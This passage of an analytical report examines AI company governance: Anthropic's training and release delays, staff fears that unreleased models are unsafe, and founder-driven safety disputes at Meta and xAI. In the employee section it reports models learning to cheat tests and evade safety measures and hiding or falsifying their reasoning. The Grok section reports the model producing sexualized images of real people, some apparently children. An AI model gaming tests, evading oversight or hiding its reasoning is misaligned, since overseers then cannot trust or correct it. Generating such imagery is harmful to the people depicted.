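| Full internal use of a frontier model | During further testing and work on controls | Stronger monitoring and controls | No, unless it also delayed a release |

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so delaying it doesn't hold back a finished product. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, combined the three delays into a six-week wait for the latest model's public release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, correctly reported that Anthropic had postponed training, but also called this a pause in the next model's release. Constantin's article kept the three delays separate,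 but its headline could suggest that customers would get the next model in January, when Anthropic planned only to start pretraining it.

The delay to general releases is the most relevant to whether safety checks work, because Anthropic found a particular weakness and changed its release dates. Amodei wrote that the company had found its classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", and that this had pushed back some launches. In the quoted passage he doesn't name the models or say how late they were, so it is hard to tell how much the company gave up.

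Anthropic restricted its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. This addressed a risk from internal use that a rule about public releases would not cover. In a separate experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to improve later models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days for a significantly more powerful model. The trial will show whether such a rule is workable, but two weeks may not be enough to find a subtle problem.

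The training delay drew the most attention and is the hardest to interpret. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no safety or security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

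A reader of that post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would use the computers for later stages of training anyway. This is possible, since outsiders can't see the company's original schedule. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. The staff reassignments are better evidence of a real sacrifice. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders from the teams that build its models.

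Competitors' difficulties may also have reduced how far Anthropic risked falling behind by delaying. OpenAI had paused some of its own training in the summer and again in September.

Anthropic's position changed quickly in 2026. In February, it dropped its commitment to pause even if other companies did not. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the events of the previous few months had convinced him that the company needed to slow the improvement of its models. Mowshowitz read the October stock market filing as meaning that the only step Anthropic would take alone was to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had unilaterally delayed its next model.

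Changing course in response to new evidence is reasonable, and in this case it made the company more cautious. But it also means that Amodei's recent essays are a better guide to Anthropic's next decision than its written policy is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considered stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He added that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, a judgment the company's leaders would have to make.

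Amodei also defended Anthropic's strategy of a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He acknowledged that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that this trade is not worth making if even the best company's practices are inadequate. In Amodei's view, a pause long enough to lose the lead would weaken Anthropic's influence over safety at other companies, so the strategy limits how long Anthropic should be willing to delay a release.

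### Investors and employees

After the announcement, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November. The company had been public for less than two weeks. Investors may have thought that better security would protect its business, or that the delay was too short to matter. They may also have reacted to something else, such as weekend rumours, which the company had not confirmed, that its AI had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

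The rise suggests that investors didn't regard the delay as very harmful, but it is little evidence of how they would respond to a six-month pause or a cancelled product. It also makes the delay weaker evidence that Anthropic will accept financial losses for safety. Amodei and the other founders own many shares and became richer that morning, though he couldn't have known how the market would react.

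Some employees were less confident than investors. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

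The employees described two main technical problems. Training that rewards a model for passing tests can also teach it to cheat, including by getting around safety measures. The most advanced models also sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it, which makes them harder to monitor. Release committees depend on tests and monitoring for much of their evidence, so both problems could make it harder for them to recognise an unsafe model, no matter how many members have a veto.

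Researchers and other employees who understood the possible consequences of releasing these models told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Several employees of leading AI companies also said that executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become. These accounts deserve some weight because the sources know more about the models than outsiders do. But the sources were anonymous, and the article doesn't say how many worked at each company or how common their views were. The sources were also mostly predicting what executives would do, not describing a specific warning that executives had overruled.

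Six days before Amodei's essay, Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and mentioned the delay to pretraining. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Some people at the companies were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is correct, and gives the trust and outside evaluators a reason to examine how Anthropic uses its unreleased models, even when no launch is planned.

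## Founder control at Meta and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at xAI each have far more personal control than any founder of Anthropic, where the founders share their special votes and the directors can dismiss the chief executive. The best-documented disputes at Meta and xAI concern body image, sexual content and children, not the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks cover, but they show what happened when staff wanted more caution than the founder did.

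### Why the two founders are hard to overrule

Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and the chair of its board. He owns roughly an eighth of the company's shares but controls about 60% of the votes, because he holds most of the shares that carry ten votes each. The directors could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then use his votes to replace them.

Musk founded xAI in 2023. His rocket company SpaceX bought it in early 2026, and he has long held most of the votes in SpaceX. The business is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, according to Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026).

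Musk also manages the product directly. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin) reports that after he left his government post in May 2025, he was constantly at xAI's offices and sometimes slept there. He repeatedly promoted "user active seconds" in meetings, a measure of how long people talk to xAI's chatbot, Grok. At Meta, by contrast, the documented disputes mostly began among executives, who then took them to Zuckerberg or cited his view.

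### Instagram's cosmetic surgery filters

In 2019, Instagram temporarily banned face filters that seemed to promote cosmetic surgery. Its executives then argued for months about whether to make the ban permanent. Their emails became public in February 2026, at a Los Angeles trial over whether Instagram and YouTube had harmed a woman who used them as a child.

Margaret Gould Stewart, then vice-president of product design, wanted a permanent ban on filters that alter features such as the nose and lips. Rolling Stone India's *Instagram Head Adam Mosseri Testifies, Says ‘Problematic Use’ Is Not ‘Clinical Addiction’* (2026) describes how other executives responded:

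- Andrew Bosworth, now chief technology officer, found the research "compelling" but worried that a strict ban would send users to less careful apps. He suggested that Zuckerberg might want to review the proposal, since there might not be enough data showing harm.
- John Hegeman, another senior executive, warned that a blanket ban could make Instagram less competitive in Asia.
- Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, supported lifting the ban in March 2020 while keeping the most extreme filters out of recommendations.

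Zuckerberg lifted the temporary ban. In April, Gould Stewart wrote to him, "I don't think it's the right call given the risks", and mentioned the pressure her teenage daughters felt about their looks.

Accounts of what Meta then allowed differ somewhat. Mosseri testified that filters promoting plastic surgery stayed banned. Zuckerberg told the jury that people could use "those filters" but that Instagram would not recommend them, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026). Both could be true if Meta banned a narrow group of filters and stopped recommending a wider one. Mosseri admitted that the company had trouble defining the line between the two groups.

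Zuckerberg explained his reasoning in a deposition for a separate case in New Mexico (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*). He said he cared about not restricting how people express themselves, and that he hadn't been convinced the anecdotal examples were "clear evidence that this was going to be harmful". Meta had consulted 18 outside experts, and the plaintiff's lawyer in Los Angeles said all of them had raised concerns (Education Week, 2026).

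Zuckerberg's standard put the burden of proof on those who wanted to keep an existing ban. Clear evidence of harm would have been hard to get without long studies of teenagers using the filters. A founder who values free expression can reasonably ask for good evidence before restricting adults, but the argument is weaker for children. Meta could have kept the ban for users under 18 while it studied the question.

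Still, founder control may not have decided this case. Bosworth, Hegeman and Mosseri all had doubts about a broad ban, so a majority vote among the executives in the emails would probably have produced the same result. A different structure would have changed the result only if it had given a veto to Gould Stewart or someone who shared her view.

The information also seems to have reached the person in charge, unlike at NASA before the Challenger launch. Zuckerberg received Gould Stewart's objection directly. He had also received emails in 2019 about "problematic use" of Meta's products and growing evidence that Facebook could harm well-being, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Better reporting to the founder would not have solved the problem, because he had heard the warning and weighed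 it differently.

Meta shut down all filters made by outside developers in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In August 2026 it agreed to ban cosmetic procedure filters for everyone under 18, as part of a proposed settlement with 51 attorneys general that could cost it up to $17 billion over ten years (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). The ban is close to a rule Meta could have adopted in 2020, although the settlement covers many other features and doesn't prove that the filters caused harm.

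### Romantic chatbots and minors

Meta released companion chatbots in early 2024. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal messages about the chatbots that the New Mexico attorney general, Raúl Torrez, later obtained. The messages concern two questions, and Zuckerberg reportedly agreed with his safety staff on one of them.

The first question was whether adults should be able to create romantic companions portrayed as under 18. Ravi Sinha, who led Meta's child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that such a product was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. In a February message, an employee reported that Zuckerberg also thought adults should not have access to such characters for romance.

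The second question was what real teenagers could do with the chatbots. Zuckerberg wanted to block "explicit" conversations for at least the younger teenagers, according to the same message. That left room for romantic conversations that weren't explicit, and perhaps for explicit ones with older teenagers. According to a summary of a 20 February meeting, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to present its policy in terms of choice and "non-censorship".

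In March, two employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots, and that colleagues were working on romantic chatbots that minors could use. One said that staff had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision". Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, also thought the approach unwise and asked whether Meta wanted to be known for sexual chatbots popular with teenagers.

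Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of "cherry-picking" documents. He said that even those documents showed Zuckerberg ordering that explicit chatbots be kept from younger users and that adults be prevented from creating underage romantic characters. This is a fair reading of the February message, but it doesn't address the claim about parental controls. The filing contains no messages written by Zuckerberg, so its evidence about his views is second-hand.

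That gap also matters outside the lawsuit. If a product leader can end an argument by saying that the founder has decided, the safety staff must either accept it or ask him directly, and few employees will want to do that often. The product leader may have reported him accurately or treated a general remark about censorship as a decision about parental controls. OpenAI had a similar problem when Sam Altman allegedly told Mira Murati what the legal department had decided. A written decision with reasons, sent to both sides, would let the safety staff check what the founder approved.

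Later evidence makes the employees' account of the product more credible. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, removed those passages after Reuters asked about them, and said approving them had been an error. Global News reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

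The departments that gave approval all worked for the same founder and may well have known that he wanted fewer restrictions. If they did, their approvals were far from independent, even though approval by that many departments looks like a consensus-seeking structure on paper. It isn't known whether any of them objected.

Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions in January 2026, about two years after launch and weeks before the New Mexico trial, and said it was preparing a new version. The restriction was substantial, but it came after press reports, a backlash in Congress and a lawsuit, so it doesn't count as a safety check delaying the release of the original chatbots. In March, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law thousands of times and set a penalty of $375 million, Fortune (2026) reported. That case was mostly about children's safety on Facebook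 and Instagram, so the verdict provides little evidence about the chatbots.

Torrez had already argued in 2024 that many decisions about young users "ultimately landed on Mr. Zuckerberg's desk" (West Hawaii Today, 2024). He was suing Meta, but the filter emails and the chatbot messages broadly support his claim.

### Automating the risk reviews

Most launches at Meta are too small for Zuckerberg to consider, and for these the company has moved towards a divisional structure in which product teams largely check their own work. NPR reported in May 2025, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and other risks. Previously, human reviewers had to approve an update before it went out to users. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire, usually receive an instant decision and a list of requirements from an AI system,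 and then confirm that it had met those requirements.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still examine new and complex problems, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. This is sensible for small changes such as button colours, because it leaves reviewers more time for products such as chatbots. But the documents indicated that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

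The questionnaire is probably the weakest point, because a team that doesn't see a risk won't describe it, and the AI system can evaluate only what the team has written. One system that reviews thousands of launches may also make the same mistake in all of them. Product teams partly decide whether a person looks at their launch, because human review is no longer the default.

Meta's published framework for its most capable models leaves the release decision to a leadership team. The team can find problems and argue for a delay, but its members report to Zuckerberg, so it is unlikely to block a launch he insists on.

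### Grok's image editing

In December 2025, xAI let everyone with an account on X, Musk's social network, edit pictures with Grok. Users quickly began asking it to put real women into bikinis or sexual poses, and Grok often did so. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

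xAI had some safeguards, but they were poorly suited to this product. X mainly found illegal images of children by comparing uploads with a database of known ones, which can't recognise a picture that Grok has just created. Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage, according to Virginia's later lawsuit. Musk said that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that xAI would fix any failure immediately.

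Former staff said xAI had relaxed its rules well before December. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI at first told several teams to skip sexual material when they labelled training data, so that Grok would not learn to make it. By summer 2025, one employee who worked on the image generator had heard that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. This person often saw requests to "undress" someone and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. A post on X about the problem had more than 27 million views in June, so the company had public evidence of it six months before making editing available to everyone.

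X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, and had found it hard to work out which team at xAI to contact. For most of 2025, xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people, compared with dozens at rivals such as OpenAI. In early December, three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour announced that they were leaving. X had laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety, according to a report by The Information cited by KEYT.

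No published document shows that Musk read these warnings and rejected them. An unnamed insider told reporters that Musk was "really unhappy" about limits on explicit content, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI in Crisis as More People Speak Out*. Ashley St. Clair said that Musk was closely involved with Grok's output and could have stopped the abuse alone. She was in a custody dispute with him, and Grok users had also depicted her. Both sources have limits, but Musk was at xAI daily, so he probably knew something of the general direction.

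The restrictions came in stages:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | xAI made image editing available to everyone on X |
| 9 January 2026 | xAI limited image tools on X to paying subscribers, but the separate Grok app stayed open to others |
| 14 January | xAI stopped Grok on X from editing real people into revealing clothes, for all users |
| 14 January | xAI blocked the generation of such images on X in places where they are illegal |
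| 14 January | California's attorney general announced an investigation |

The first restriction, which limited image generation to paying subscribers, followed widespread condemnation (Nolan, 2026). It made little sense as a safety measure, since a subscriber can misuse the tool as easily as anyone else. It may have discouraged anonymous users, which DW reported was xAI's stated purpose. A larger problem was that people could still make pictures in the separate app without paying, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

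The wider block took another five days. It came on the day California's attorney general announced an investigation, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). By then, Malaysia and Indonesia had announced temporary bans and other governments were investigating. xAI may already have been working on the block, so the Californian investigation may not have caused it. But there is no sign that an internal review prompted it, and public and official pressure is the best explanation for the timing. Even after the block, the *Washington Post* found that Americans could still create such images of real people in the Grok app.

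None of this counts as a safety check holding back a release, and the delay harmed the people in the pictures. At the estimated rate, each extra day meant roughly 270,000 more sexualized images. Average daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same days of December. The scandal may not have caused the rise, but xAI had little commercial reason to hurry.

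### What has changed at xAI

After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including some in detecting abuse and protecting children. More than 30 states and territories asked it to remove the images already made and to let X users decide whether Grok could edit their content, according to the DC Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. A larger safety team would help, but how much depends on whether it can hold back a feature that Musk wants.

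Baltimore sued the company in March 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Virginia and Oregon followed on 23 November. Virginia argues that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature" of a plan to attract users, and that the company misled people about the January restrictions. The company replied that it acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool, and that it reports offenders to the police.

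xAI has also sued one of those users, a man in South Carolina who allegedly made child sexual abuse material with Grok, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. A user who does this is responsible for it, but so is a company that gave the tool to millions of people after its own staff had warned about that use. The courts have yet to decide how much of the legal responsibility falls on each.

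Musk's testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI is some evidence of how closely he follows formal safety work. In April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked him about the company's "safety card", an informal name for a system card. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reported that Musk smiled and answered, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reported that he admitted not knowing what safety cards are, although xAI publishes them.

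This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because xAI calls its own documents "model cards" and the unfamiliar name may have confused him. He may also have been mocking a hostile lawyer. But if he didn't recognise the idea, then the person with the final say over Grok doesn't use the main document that describes its risks. In that case, either whoever briefs him would hold the real authority over safety or nobody would.

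### Can only a founder afford to stop?

The best argument for founder control is that holding back a model can be very expensive, and a board may fire a hired chief executive who gives up a year's revenue to do it. Zuckerberg doesn't have this problem. He has spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality despite complaints from investors, and could presumably accept a similar loss to hold back a dangerous model. Musk made a related argument in court, saying that people building very advanced AI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns". He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company.

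A founder with secure control need not fear dismissal but still has a financial motive. If Meta were worth $1.5 trillion, a 1% fall in its share price would cost someone who owned an eighth of the company nearly $1.9 billion. Few hired executives have that much at stake. A founder may care less about the money because he already has so much, but he may care a great deal about beating a rival. Grok's poor position in the app rankings reportedly bothered Musk.

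Founders sometimes delay or withhold releases. Anthropic's founders kept their first chatbot from the public in 2022 and delayed other releases in 2026. Meta announced a speech generator called Voicebox in 2023 but withheld the model and its code because people might misuse them, though it isn't clear that Zuckerberg made that decision. He also reportedly supported limits on explicit chatbots for younger teenagers. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but he founded xAI the same year, and there appears to be no public case of him delaying a Grok release for safety. Savitt suggested to the jury that Musk worried more about safety when somebody else was in charge.

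These examples suggest that a founder whose control is secure can stop a release quickly, and keep it stopped, when worried about a particular danger. That is a narrower claim than founders' defenders usually make. The same control lets a founder who isn't worried ignore nearly everyone, and at Meta and xAI the people who disagreed had no veto. Concern about one danger also doesn't carry over to another. Musk has warned for years that AI could kill everyone, yet xAI released an image editor that made abuse easy.

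Prosecutors, regulators and juries have changed what both companies offer, so it is slightly too strong to say that nobody can stop a founder. But they acted after the launch, in Meta's case years after. The states' cases against Meta relied partly on internal documents obtained by suing, whereas anyone on X could see what Grok was producing. Outside pressure also works better against harms with many identifiable victims than against a rare catastrophe, where the first lawsuit would come too late.

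For that kind of risk, a founder-controlled company needs a check that works before launch and that the founder can't remove when he finds it inconvenient. Meta's proposed settlement contains a limited version. An independent auditor would have wide access to the company's information and could take concerns directly to the attorneys general without Zuckerberg's permission. With such an auditor in place, an employee in Gould Stewart's position could have written to someone besides Zuckerberg. But the auditor would oversee the protections for young users on Facebook and Instagram, not the release of new AI models, and couldn't veto anything.
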